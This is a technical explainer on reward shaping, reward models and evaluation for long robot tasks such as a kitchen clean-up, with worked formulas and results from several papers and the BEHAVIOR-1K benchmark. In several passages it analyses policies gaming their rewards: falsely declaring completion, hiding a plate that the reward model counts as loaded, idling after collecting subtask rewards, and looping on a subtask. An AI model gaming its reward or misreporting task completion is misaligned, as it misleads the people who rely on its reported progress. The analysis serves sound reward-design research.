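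Without the second condition, the robot can do better by falsely declaring that it has finished. Suppose a declaration ends the attempt and Φ keeps its last value instead of going to zero. At a score of 0.9, declaring immediately is worth 0.89 after discounting. Finishing the work in another 100 steps brings the task reward of 1 and a final potential of 1, but discounting reduces their combined value to 0.74.

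Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Other kinds may be harmless in a particular kitchen, but showing that would require knowing how that kitchen works.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast learning will be. Learning would be very fast if Φ equaled the best total reward still obtainable from each situation. The expected shaped reward would then be zero for the best action and negative for every other, so each mistake would show up immediately. A progress score is a rough substitute for this ideal potential.

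On a twenty-minute task, the shaped reward can also be negative at almost every step, even if the robot does everything right. Steady work raises the score by 1/12,000 per step, but with a discount of 0.99, the formula also subtracts 1% of the current score, which exceeds the gain after the first ten seconds. The comparison between actions is still correct, because standing still earns even less. With a discount of 0.9999, steady work earns a positive reward until the score reaches about 0.83.

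### A potential that remembers

In the kitchen, Φ should depend on the record of completed subtasks as well as the current image. Suppose the robot has opened the dishwasher, loaded everything and added detergent, for a score of 8/12. It then shuts the door. If the score counts only what the camera can see, it falls to nearly zero, and the robot gets a reward of about −0.67 for a correct step. Opening the door again would earn most of that back. The theorem still holds, so the best policy is unchanged, but the extra reward makes that policy harder to learn. If Φ also uses the record, the score rises to 9/12 and closing the door earns 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.67, or about 0.08.

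The policy and the network that predicts future reward both need the same record that determines the potential Φ, because shaping lowers the correct prediction for each situation by Φ. Two closed dishwashers can look identical while only one contains detergent, so their records, potentials and correct predictions differ. A network that receives only the image has to predict an average of the two. The extra rewards still cancel over the whole attempt, but learning from individual steps becomes noisier. Reward machines solve the same problem by including the machine's current state in the policy's input.

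A brief scoring error does limited damage under this rule. If the reward model momentarily mistakes the second dish for the fifth, the robot gains about 0.25 and then loses it. If only increases earned a reward, the robot would keep the 0.25 and could earn it again by recreating the misleading view.

### Plain differences and the "semantic trap"

Many systems leave out γ and use the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the reward. The two rules are identical without discounting, but with it the values of Φ no longer cancel exactly. The next table compares the five rules at a discount of 0.99. In the last two columns, a robot that has finished nine subtasks loses one dish from the rack and then loads it again, each in a single step.

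| Payment | Waiting at 0.9 for 500 steps | Losing a dish | Loading it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | +89 | +0.67 | +0.75 |
| Increases only | 0 | 0 | +0.083 |
| New highs only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain differences | 0 | −0.083 | +0.083 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.89 | −0.090 | +0.076 |

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that plain differences create a "semantic trap", in which a robot learns to reach a high score and stay there instead of finishing. They show that over T steps, the discounted differences add up to

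−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2)Φ(s_(T−1))] + γ^(T−1)Φ(s_T).

If an attempt never ends, the last term disappears, leaving only a reward for a high score at every step. They therefore conclude that the robot will stagnate.

The conclusion doesn't follow in the simplest case, although the algebra is right. A robot that starts at 0.9 and waits forever earns a total of 0, as the table suggests. If it finishes and the score stays at 1, it earns 0.1. It earns the same if finishing ends the attempt, because the last term still counts. The robot would appear to lose by finishing only if someone dropped that term when the attempt ended.

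Plain score differences can still cause stagnation when finishing is risky, a case that Tan and colleagues also mention. Suppose the robot's score is 0.9 and its last step succeeds with probability p, while failure permanently drops the score to 0.4. The expected reward for trying is 0.1p − 0.5(1 − p), which is negative unless p is above 83%. Adding a reward of 1 for completing the task lowers that threshold to 31%. With potential-based shaping and the same completion reward, trying is better than waiting forever whenever p is above zero, as it is with the sparse reward alone.

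Speed can create the same conflict. With plain differences and no completion reward, a shortcut that jumps to a score of 0.9 and gets stuck there earns more reward than a method that jumps to 1.0 eleven steps later, because discounting over those eleven steps multiplies the later reward by 0.99^11, which is slightly less than 0.9.

### What Robo-Dopamine's experiments show

Robo-Dopamine estimates Φ with a VLM that compares two moments of an attempt, using images from several cameras along with images of the start and the goal. It expresses progress as a share of the distance remaining, and setbacks as a share of the distance already covered, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 is +50% and going back is −33%. Adding up these changes always keeps the score between 0 and 1, but errors still accumulate, so the method averages this running estimate with one measured directly from the start and one measured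 back from the goal.

On three real tasks, the full system averaged 85.0% success. With only one of the three estimates, it averaged between 62.5% and 70.0%. Without potential-based shaping, it averaged 41.3%, and Tan and colleagues report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stopped there. This is strong evidence that the form of the reward matters, though it doesn't show whether the robot stopped because of risk, errors in the score or something else.

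Comparisons with a sparse reward test the theorem more directly, because shaping should speed up learning without changing the best policy. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with the sparse reward. Shaping reached 80% of its final success rate in 395 attempts, compared with 560 for the sparse reward. On eight real tasks, the success rates were 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% with the sparse reward, but the two systems also used different training algorithms, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone. The real training took about 150 attempts in an hour, or 24 seconds each, so these tasks are much shorter than the kitchen clean-up.

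Robo-Dopamine uses the same score for the completion reward and the shaping. The program counts the task as complete when the score reaches 0.95, so nobody has to watch the robot. With twelve equal subtasks, 0.95 corresponds to 11.4 subtasks, so the kitchen robot would get the full completion reward after finishing eleven subtasks and wiping 40% of the counter. Potential-based shaping can't correct this, because it preserves the best policy for the reward as written. A separate test of success, such as a different model judging a photograph of the counter, would keep errors in the progress score out of the completion reward.

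### Good subtasks that make a bad whole

Suppose the robot drops the first plate into the middle of the rack in 60 seconds, instead of taking 100 seconds to slot it in at the side. The subtask is complete because the plate is in the rack, but the plate blocks several slots, so each of the other five dishes takes 130 seconds instead of 100. The robot saves 40 seconds on the first plate but loses 150 on the others, so loading all six dishes takes 110 seconds longer.

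If the reference time is 100 seconds, StructRL's pace formula would give a reward of 0.375 for the quick plate and 0.30 for the careful one. After the quick placement, each of the five later dishes would bring 0.26 instead of 0.30. The total reward over all six dishes would therefore favour careful work, with 1.80 for the careful robot and 1.68 for the hasty one. A policy trained only to maximise its reward for the first plate will still choose the quick placement.

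*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes MAXQ, which divides the value of a choice into the reward earned during the chosen subtask and the reward earned afterwards while completing the larger task. In one example, a simulated taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for delivering a passenger. It needs one move to reach the passenger, one action for the pickup and eight for the delivery, so the value at the start is −1 − 1 + (20 − 8) = 10. This division makes learning easier because the same policy for driving to a given place can serve both the pickup and the delivery.

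Dietterich distinguishes two meanings of "best" for a policy built from subtasks. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward among all policies that fit the given division into subtasks. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of any smaller subtasks inside it. MAXQ's learning algorithm finds a recursively optimal policy. This lets the robot learn each subtask without considering what comes before or after it, but the total reward can be lower than that of a hierarchically optimal policy.

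In his example, a robot has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next, and it loses 1 point per move. The room has two doors. The goal is two moves away from just beyond the upper door and six moves away from just beyond the lower one. If the subtask is only to leave the room, a robot that is slightly closer to the lower door will use it, saving a move or two but adding four later. Ending the subtask with a reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one fixes this. The recursively optimal policy is then also hierarchically optimal, as long as the robot can use all its basic actions within the subtask.

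In the kitchen, the equivalent would be to score a loaded plate by how long the remaining dishes will take to load. The quick placement saves 40 seconds but leaves 650 seconds of loading, compared with 500 after the careful one. These times are hard to know in advance. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm that starts with guesses and revises them, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which may take as long as learning without subtasks. In practice, he divided the endings into good and bad and gave all the bad ones the same large penalty, such as −100. For a plate, a stricter completion test could require it to stand upright in a slot.

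Training one policy on the whole attempt also helps, but only if the discount factor is high enough for later losses to affect earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the extra time for the later dishes would barely affect how the robot learns to place the first plate.

Badly chosen subtask endings can also create loops. In the two-room example, suppose the second room's subtask ends either at the goal or when the robot leaves the room. A door is closer than the goal from most positions, so the robot walks back into the first room, leaves it as instructed, and repeats this forever. Similarly, if "load a dish" ended whenever the gripper was empty, a kitchen robot could keep putting the plate back on the counter and picking it up again without ever loading it.

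### Rewards for choosing a subtask and for carrying it out

A kitchen's owner may also care how the robot works. They may want it to load all the glasses before any plates, or to keep away from the cat's bowl while carrying leftovers. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) write separate rewards for these two kinds of request. The high-level reward depends on the previous subtask, the current situation and the next subtask, so it can reward choosing another glass after a glass. The low-level reward depends on the situation, the current subtask and the action, so it can penalise passing the bowl only when the robot is carrying leftovers.

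They prove that this pair can express some requests that a single reward based on the situation and action cannot. This is because their definition of the situation doesn't include the previous or current subtask. Adding these to the situation would remove the limitation, in the same way as adding a reward machine's state or a record of completed subtasks.

In the L2HR method, GPT-4o turns written requests into reward programs. L2HR discards programs that don't run or that use unavailable information. It trains low-level policies with the rest and keeps the policies that complete their subtasks. Then it trains high-level policies to choose among the subtasks. L2HR adds the rewards from the written requests to the ordinary rewards for completing the task and its subtasks, so the robot is still trained to do the task.

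The researchers tested this in three simulations. In a rescue task, the robot had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another and avoid hazards while carrying them. In a household task, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid a stool only when handling eggs. In a salad task, it had to chop the ingredients in a certain order. The table gives the percentage of policies that followed the requests as well as possible, counting only reward programs whose policies completed the task.

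| Task | No reward for the requests | Single reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0 | 12.5 | 69.2 |
| Apples and eggs | 0 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Salad | 0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |

The salad result is the most informative, because a single reward could have expressed that request. To write one, GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the robot was chopping, and only one of its programs did this correctly. With separate rewards, it could refer directly to the subtask "chop onion". Separate rewards therefore did better partly because they were easier to write. However, the samples are small, with at most 24 programs for each method and task, and GPT-4o received requests already divided into high-level and low-level ones only when it wrote separate rewards.

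Ratings from people who watched videos of the policies agreed with these measurements. Thirty participants, half for the rescue task and half for the salad task, rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot followed the instructions. For delivering one type at a time, the ratings averaged 4.76 with separate rewards and 2.42 with a single reward. For the chopping order, they averaged 4.47 and 1.70.

Separate rewards don't remove the problem of the blocked rack. L2HR trains the low-level policies first, and the high-level policy can only choose which one to use next. If the policy for loading a plate has learned the quick placement, reordering the subtasks won't fix that. Someone would have to foresee the problem and include "leave room for the other dishes" in the low-level request. The simulated tasks have only five to eight subtasks, each lasting up to about thirty steps.

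### How much harm a wrong score can do

The same reward model can weight recordings for a policy to copy, provide rewards for training a policy on a fixed set of recordings, or reward a robot as it practises. Mistakes in the scores usually do the least harm when the policy copies weighted recordings and the most when the robot learns by practising.

Suppose the model mistakenly counts a plate hidden behind the sink as loaded. This probably has no effect when the policy learns by weighted copying of human demonstrations, because the operators don't hide plates. Even if one did, SARM's weights range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for average progress, so the mistake could at most double that moment's influence. The policy also never searches for behaviour that the model overrates. A poor score can still waste good demonstrations, as the weaker T-shirt folding results with ReWiND suggest.

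Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed set of recordings, but it aims to find behaviour that earns more than the average of what it was shown. One common method, advantage-weighted regression, copies each action with weight

exp(A/β),

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The constant β controls how strongly the policy favours high advantages. If β is 0.1, a false credit for one of twelve subtasks multiplies the weight by exp(0.083/0.1), or about 2.3. If the robot hid a plate in one of 200 recorded attempts, the new policy would do so in about one of 87. That is worse than before, but still rare.

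In online reinforcement learning, the robot then records new attempts with the new policy, so the mistake compounds. If each round multiplies the odds of hiding a plate by 2.3, the robot hides one in more than half of its attempts after seven rounds. This calculation assumes that the policy copies its weighted data perfectly and that the false advantage stays the same, but it shows how a rare error in the recordings can become common during practice.

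Robo-Dopamine has an optional safeguard against this. In an unfamiliar situation, its estimates from the start and from the goal tend to differ. The larger the difference relative to the score, the less the program changes the previous score. The safeguard wouldn't help with the hidden plate if both estimates counted it as loaded.

Unlike recordings, practice also exposes the robot to the consequences of its own mistakes and lets a person correct them. *IG-RFT* combines the three approaches on four real tasks, such as packing a parcel and bagging fruit. It first trains a VLA to copy demonstrations, then applies offline reinforcement learning to the same demonstrations, and finally lets the robot practise while an operator takes over when progress stalls or failure looks likely. The figures are average success rates over twenty trials per task.

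| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 18.8% |
| Then offline reinforcement learning | 40.0% |
| Copying, then practice with corrections | 63.8% |
| All three stages | 85.0% |

Practice with corrections made the largest difference, but the offline stage added 21 points to the final result. Much of the gain from practice may come from the operator, whose corrections give the policy new examples of good actions where it needs them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the reward would be safe to use during unsupervised practice.

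### IG-RFT's mixed reward

*IG-RFT* adds a reward for the whole attempt to a reward for its subtasks. The first pays 1/T at each of the T steps of a successful attempt, for a total of 1, and nothing in a failed attempt. The second is a plain difference in a potential that depends on the elapsed fraction of the attempt, ρ = t/T:

Φ(ρ) = C[w₁σ((ρ − k₁)/ε) + … + w_Kσ((ρ − k_K)/ε)].

Here kᵢ is the time the robot completed subtask i, and wᵢ is that subtask's weight. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the potential rises by about wᵢ around each completion. The constant ε sets how gradual the rise is, and C scales the total. A VLM divides the demonstrations into subtasks.

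The system uses no discount, so a plain difference in potential has the right form for potential-based shaping. But this potential can only rise, so the robot loses no reward if a plate comes out after its subtask was marked as complete. The program computes the rewards after the attempt because ρ depends on when the attempt ended. During practice, a learned value network predicts the remaining reward from the robot's observations.

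The reward for the whole attempt can even favor a pause over fast work. *IG-RFT* defines the advantage over a short period as the reward earned in it, plus the predicted remaining reward at its end, minus the prediction at its start. If the robot pauses for one minute during a successful twenty-minute clean-up, it earns 1/20, or 0.05, and the prediction stays the same because the kitchen hasn't changed. The advantage is +0.05. If the robot does two minutes of normal work in that minute, it earns the same 0.05, but the predicted remaining reward falls by 0.10. The advantage is −0.05, so the policy would copy the pause more strongly than the fast work.

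This follows from the published formulas for that part of the reward alone. It is a milder form of the waiting problem, since finishing sooner leaves less reward to collect. The reward still favours successful attempts over failed ones, which may be why it was useful. Removing it lowered average success on two tasks from 77.5% to 67.5%, though with twenty trials per task, a gap that size could be due to chance. The average share of subtasks completed fell from 0.92 to 0.81. Without the reward for subtasks, it fell to 0.61.

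For the kitchen, a safer version would give the reward for the whole attempt only at the end, after a separate test confirms success. It would compute the subtask reward from a record that can go down as well as up. With a discount close to 1, the final reward would still count at the start of the task. Nobody has tested this combination on a twenty-minute task, so starting with weighted copying is more cautious.

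## Testing a reward model before relying on it

A reward model for the kitchen clean-up needs several tests, because a model can pass any one of them and still be useless as a reward. It makes sense to start with the tests that need only recordings, since they take no robot time, and to run tests on the robot last. The recordings should not have been used to train the model or choose its settings. If the model will score the robot while it works, the tests should also hide all images from after the moment being scored. Cao and colleagues scored recorded attempts, so Grana could use later images and may be less accurate live.

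### Frame order

The usual first test checks whether later frames of a successful run get higher scores. It ranks n frames by time and again by score, then computes Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a frame's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The test needs no labels, only videos of successful runs.

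A score equal to the elapsed time gets a perfect correlation of 1, because every frame has the same rank in both orders and so every d is zero. A flawless count of finished subtasks gets slightly less, 0.997 on a run with twelve equally long subtasks, because all the frames within a subtask tie. Halving or squaring all of a model's scores doesn't change the correlation, since neither changes their order.

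Zhang and colleagues describe this test as a measure of chronological consistency, not of calibration. A low correlation on a clean run reveals a real fault, but a high correlation is only weak evidence that the model recognises progress. For example, ProcVLM's correlation was much higher after one demonstration per task, but it may have learned either to recognise progress or only what early and late frames look like.

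Two additions make the test more informative. Freezing the video for a minute shows whether the score merely tracks elapsed time. The correct score stays level during the freeze, while a clock that runs from 0 to 1 over twenty minutes rises by 0.05. Changing the instruction shows whether the model takes the task into account. Zhang and colleagues point out that a smooth, plausible curve can still be wrong if the model ignores the task. A video of a robot loading plates should get a low score for "put the leftovers in the fridge".

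### Error in subtask units

The next test compares the model's scores with correct scores, which requires people to annotate some recordings. The same error in whole-task progress covers more of a subtask when the task has more subtasks. An error of 0.05 is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 of a subtask in the twelve-subtask clean-up, but it would be 0.15 in a three-subtask task and 0.9 in an eighteen-subtask task.

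A model that always outputs 0.5 is a useful baseline for these figures. Its root-mean-square error is 0.29 on an attempt that advances steadily from 0 to 1, or about 3.5 subtasks in the kitchen and 2.9 on a task with ten. The untrained VLM behind Grana had an error of 4.5 subtasks when it estimated progress directly on the ten-subtask red car, so it probably did worse than this baseline.

An average can also hide rare, large mistakes. A model that is always off by 0.6 of a subtask has the same root-mean-square error, 0.6, as one that is right 99% of the time and off by six subtasks the other 1%. In a twenty-minute attempt, that 1% is twelve seconds in which the robot might appear to have loaded all the dishes. Reporting the share of frames that are wrong by more than one subtask would distinguish the two models.

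Policies learn from changes in the score, so the accuracy of those changes needs to be measured separately. At a steady pace, the kitchen robot completes a tenth of a subtask in ten seconds. If the model's error changes by 0.2 of a subtask in that time, the score may fall even though the robot has made progress. Annotated recordings make it easy to check how often the predicted change over ten seconds has the right sign.

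### Failures and recoveries

Recordings of successful attempts can't show whether a reward model detects failure. One test, used for Robometer, is to have the model rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. On Robometer's public test set, Grana's average agreement with the correct order was 0.688, and Robometer's was 0.655 in the first version of its paper, but Robometer was ahead on three of the six groups of recordings. A model could also rank every attempt correctly and still give wrong scores, such as 0.9 for a half-finished kitchen task.

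Cao and colleagues use two measures of how well a reward model scores what happens within an attempt. For one of them, Q-Rank, annotators mark moments when the robot executes each subtask well or poorly. The test pairs a good moment with a poor one from the same subtask in a different attempt, and Q-Rank is the percentage of pairs in which the good moment scores higher. Random scoring gives 50% on average.

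Down–Up tests whether a reward model's score falls after a failure and rises again once the robot recovers. Each test case pairs an annotated failure with a later moment when the robot is doing the same subtask well. The model passes if its lowest score in the three seconds after the failure begins is below both its last score before the failure and its score at the later moment. Down–Up is the percentage of cases the model passes. A model that only tracks elapsed time gets 0 because its score never falls.

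Random scores often pass Down–Up because the lowest of several random numbers is likely to be below two others. If the three-second window contains k scores, the chance of passing is k/(k + 2). Cao and colleagues scored the attempts about once a second, so k is about 3 and random scores would pass about 60% of the time.

They applied both measures to Robometer with different training labels.

| Robometer's training | Airplane, Q-Rank | Airplane, Down–Up | Red car, Q-Rank | Red car, Down–Up |
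|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 69.0 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 68.5 |
| Trained with its original kind of label | 63.9 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 49.3 |
| Trained with Grana's labels | 83.8 | 70.2 | 87.0 | 84.9 |
| Random scores | 50 | About 60 | 50 | About 60 |

The rise in Q-Rank from 44.5 to 87.0 on the car overstates the effect of the labels, because training with the original kind of label already raised it to 76.0. The remaining 11 points are uncertain because each task has only twelve poor moments. If each appears in equally many pairs, misjudging one can change Q-Rank by about 8 points. The labels made a larger difference to Down–Up on the car, which rose from 49.3 to 84.9. On the airplane, the released model responded to failures no better than random scores would, and the best version was only about ten points above that.

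Neither measure accounts for the size of the change. When a plate slides out after eight finished subtasks, the score should fall from 0.67 to 0.58, but a model whose score falls to 0.66 or 0.17 also passes if the score rises again afterwards. Measuring the error in subtasks just after the failure would distinguish these cases. It would also help to apply the Down–Up rule at random moments of normal work, where a good model should rarely pass but one with erratic scores will pass almost as often as it does after real failures.

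### Other orders and missing prerequisites

Even if the dishes are treated as interchangeable, the kitchen task graph allows 218 orders, which is too many to film. A few well-chosen pairs of recordings can reveal the main faults. For example, the robot could put the leftovers away and then open the dishwasher in one recording, and do the same two steps in the opposite order in the other. Both recordings should end with a score of 2/12, or 0.17, however long each took. A model that follows one fixed list of steps may give them quite different scores.

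A pair of recordings that tests for missing prerequisites should end with the same view. In both, the robot opens the dishwasher, loads six dishes and closes the door, but it adds detergent in only one. The correct scores are 9/12 with detergent and 7/12 without, because closing the door doesn't count until the detergent is in. If the robot then wipes the sink for several minutes, the pair also tests how long the model's memory lasts. In a third recording, the robot could reopen the door, add the detergent and close the door again, which should raise the score to 9/12.

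Filming these mistakes is better than editing them into existing videos, because edits like those used to test RoboLongR leave visible jumps that can reveal the answer.

The tests should include some recordings with no definite answer. If no camera saw inside the dishwasher, the correct output for the detergent's status is "unknown". Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even when its average error is low. Tests should also include a moved camera, unfamiliar plates and an object blocking the view, since all of these are likely in a real kitchen.

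### Whether lower error means better policies

These tests are useful for choosing a reward model only if models that do better on them also produce better policies. Cao and colleagues found some evidence of this. They ranked four reward models by their average error on 50 new tasks, then used each to train policies on two of those tasks, inserting a star and moving tubes. On both, a reward model with lower error led to an equal or higher success rate.

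If error were unrelated to success, four models would fall into the predicted order one time in 24 on a single task, and one time in 576 on two independent tasks. The evidence is weaker than that because ties count as agreement, each success rate comes from only 20 or 12 trials, and Grana's lead over the next best model was three successes on each task. Both tasks are also short, and the policies learned from fixed recordings, which gave them little opportunity to exploit errors.

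On the longer tasks, the airplane and the red car, SARM2's error with 100 labelled attempts was below half a subtask, the lowest average among the models compared with Grana. But policies trained with its weights did no better than those trained without weights. With twelve trials per policy, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Perfect detection isn't enough either. Yin and colleagues got perfect detection from the simulator, but fifty-two rewards per task still produced worse policies than a single reward at the end. Testing a model's scores on recordings can't reveal this problem, so the last test has to be training a policy with the model.

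That policy test needs a separate way to judge success. Evaluators should also watch the attempts that earned the most reward, especially those that failed. In StructRL's experiments, for example, the idle robots had already collected their subtask rewards. The new policy's attempts should then go into the test set, because they contain situations that the earlier recordings didn't.

### How many trials

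On the airplane, the policy trained with Grana's weights succeeded in 7 of 12 first-round trials, and the unweighted policy in 5 of 12. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates for such a result. If the observed rate is p and the number of trials is n, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
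|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 58% | 32–81% |
| 5 of 12 | 42% | 19–68% |

The intervals overlap so much that either policy could be the better one. If both succeeded half the time, their results would still differ by at least two successes in 54% of such experiments. Detecting a difference between true success rates of 58% and 42% four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 140 trials of each policy. At twenty minutes per trial, those 280 trials would take about 93 hours of robot time.

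Detecting a very large difference takes far fewer trials. When Grana helped choose actions for the toy tractor, success rose from 2 of 10 to 9 of 10, and the confidence intervals, 6–51% and 60–98%, don't overlap. Cao and colleagues also started both policies from the same layouts, which removes some of the luck from the comparison.

Likewise, a reward model that correctly handles all 30 test recordings with a missing prerequisite could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10% on such recordings.

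Counting completed subtasks gives more information per attempt than recording only whether the whole task succeeded. Suppose two policies complete each of a kitchen task's 12 subtasks 80% and 85% of the time. Their success rates for the whole task are about 7% and 14%, and telling them apart takes about 270 attempts each. If the robot can try every subtask in every attempt and failures are independent, comparing subtask completions takes about 75 attempts each. In practice, one failure often causes later subtasks to fail, so the reduction would be smaller. Benchmarks for long tasks give partial credit because it makes policies easier to compare.

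### Partial credit in BEHAVIOR-1K

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities. Its 2026 competition uses 100 of them, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and the robot has two arms and a wheeled base. The main score, called the Q-score, is the fraction of a task's goal conditions that an attempt meets (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). If a task has several acceptable goals, the score is based on the one that the result matches best (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Challenge Leaderboard*).

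A Q-score for the kitchen clean-up might have ten conditions: six dishes in the dishwasher, detergent in its compartment, the dishwasher running, the leftovers in the fridge and a clean counter. Opening the dishwasher door wouldn't count because it is only an intermediate step. If the robot leaves one dish in the sink but does everything else, its Q-score is 0.9. The subtask record gives 8/12, or 0.67, because closing, starting and wiping don't count until all six dishes are loaded. The Q-score is a reasonable grade for the finished kitchen, but it doesn't account for the order of the work, and it relies on the simulator's data about every object.

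*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the second-placed team, gives the official results on hidden test instances. The last column can be calculated from the other two because every full success has a Q-score of 1.

| Entry | Q-score | Full success | Average Q-score of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first place (50 tasks) | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| 2026, first place (100 tasks) | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
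| 2026, second place | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |
| 2026, third place | 0.596 | 39.6% | 0.33 |

Even the winner completed fewer than half of its attempts. Its failed attempts met 39% of the goal conditions on average, which a plain success rate would ignore. The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 competition added 50 tasks and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human duration. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, raised their score on the original 50 tasks from 0.260 to 0.371 and finished ninth in 2026.

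Hidden test instances matter because teams can tune their systems to the public ones. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a system called A²-MEAS had a Q-score of 0.641 and 45.4% full success on the public instances. The official hidden-test results list a method of the same name at 0.498 and 32.0%, though it may be a different version. The second-placed system scored almost the same on both sets of instances.

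Choosing the best of several runs can inflate scores much more. In their own evaluations, He and colleagues averaged a Q-score of 0.613 and 40.9% full success. When they took the best past result for each test instance, these rose to 0.891 and 79.5%. They present the higher figures as an optimistic upper bound, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid submitting results chosen this way.

### A clock as the competitor

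He and colleagues also compared a learned progress estimator with a clock. Their policy receives a stage number along with its camera images, and they took that number either from the estimator or from the elapsed time. Over all 100 tasks, the policy had a Q-score of 0.494 and a full success rate of 26.9% with the estimator, compared with 0.480 and 25.2% with the clock. With ten attempts per task, that is 17 more successes in 1,000 attempts, which could be due to chance.

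The estimator could hardly have done much better, because its training labels were equal slices of each demonstration's duration. Larchenko and colleagues compared these slices with annotations of what the robot was doing. On average, only half of the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step, and the boundaries between slices were no closer to real step boundaries than random ones. The researchers replaced 1,093 time slices with 413 stages based on the annotations. Where people had done parts of a task in different orders, the researchers used a stage that doesn't depend on the order.

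On 24 tasks, He and colleagues raised full success further, from 52.5% to 56.3%, by recognising the current skill and looking up the stage that usually goes with it. They chose those tasks because skills and stages matched well there, so the gain may not extend to the others.

### The longest tests

The longest tests of these reward methods are still much shorter than a twenty-minute task. The table includes StructRL, although that method has no learned reward model.

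| Method and task | Length | Subtasks | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grana, airplane and red car | 3–5 minutes | Up to 9 and 10 | Real |
| Grana, Pupgo car | Not stated | Up to 18 | Real |
| SARM, T-shirt folding | Demonstrations of 1–3 minutes, policy trials of up to 5 | 5 or 8 | Real |
| SARM2, folding crumpled shorts | Policy trials of up to 4 minutes | No fixed list | Real |
| StructRL, kitchen tasks | Up to 2,900 steps | 2.4 on average | Simulated |
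| Robometer, tabletop tasks | Up to 550 steps | Not divided | Simulated |
| RoboLongR, household tasks | Up to 500 steps | No fixed list | Simulated |

Cao and colleagues also give a price for scoring recordings that average 340 seconds (5.7 minutes), the longest stated average for any of these methods. No test in the table has a stated length above ten minutes, though longer tests of reward models may exist.

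Some BEHAVIOR tasks last about as long as the kitchen clean-up. Human demonstrations average 5.9 minutes in the 2026 competition, and *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) gives an average of 14 minutes for the longest tasks of 2025, which the 2026 set includes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge rules allow one second of computing time per step, or about 10.85 hours for the longest task. That implies about 39,000 steps, or about 22 minutes of simulated time at 30 steps a second. The progress estimator of He and colleagues ran on all 100 tasks, so it has been used on attempts of about this length. But it guided a policy rather than providing a reward, and the competition graded only the policy's results.

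In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents used the competition's partial score as feedback for learning. They practised six of the 2025 tasks for 128 attempts each, and received the score and a report on which goal conditions they had missed and why. The simulator supplied the score, so the study doesn't test whether a reward model could produce it from camera images.

BEHAVIOR could provide such a test. Its 20,000 demonstrations have skill annotations, and the raw files record the simulator's state at every step. Researchers could use both to calculate correct progress scores for the longest tasks, then compare those scores with a reward model's estimates from the robot's camera images. Demonstrations contain few serious failures, so the test would also need recordings of policies attempting the same tasks, including their many failed attempts.
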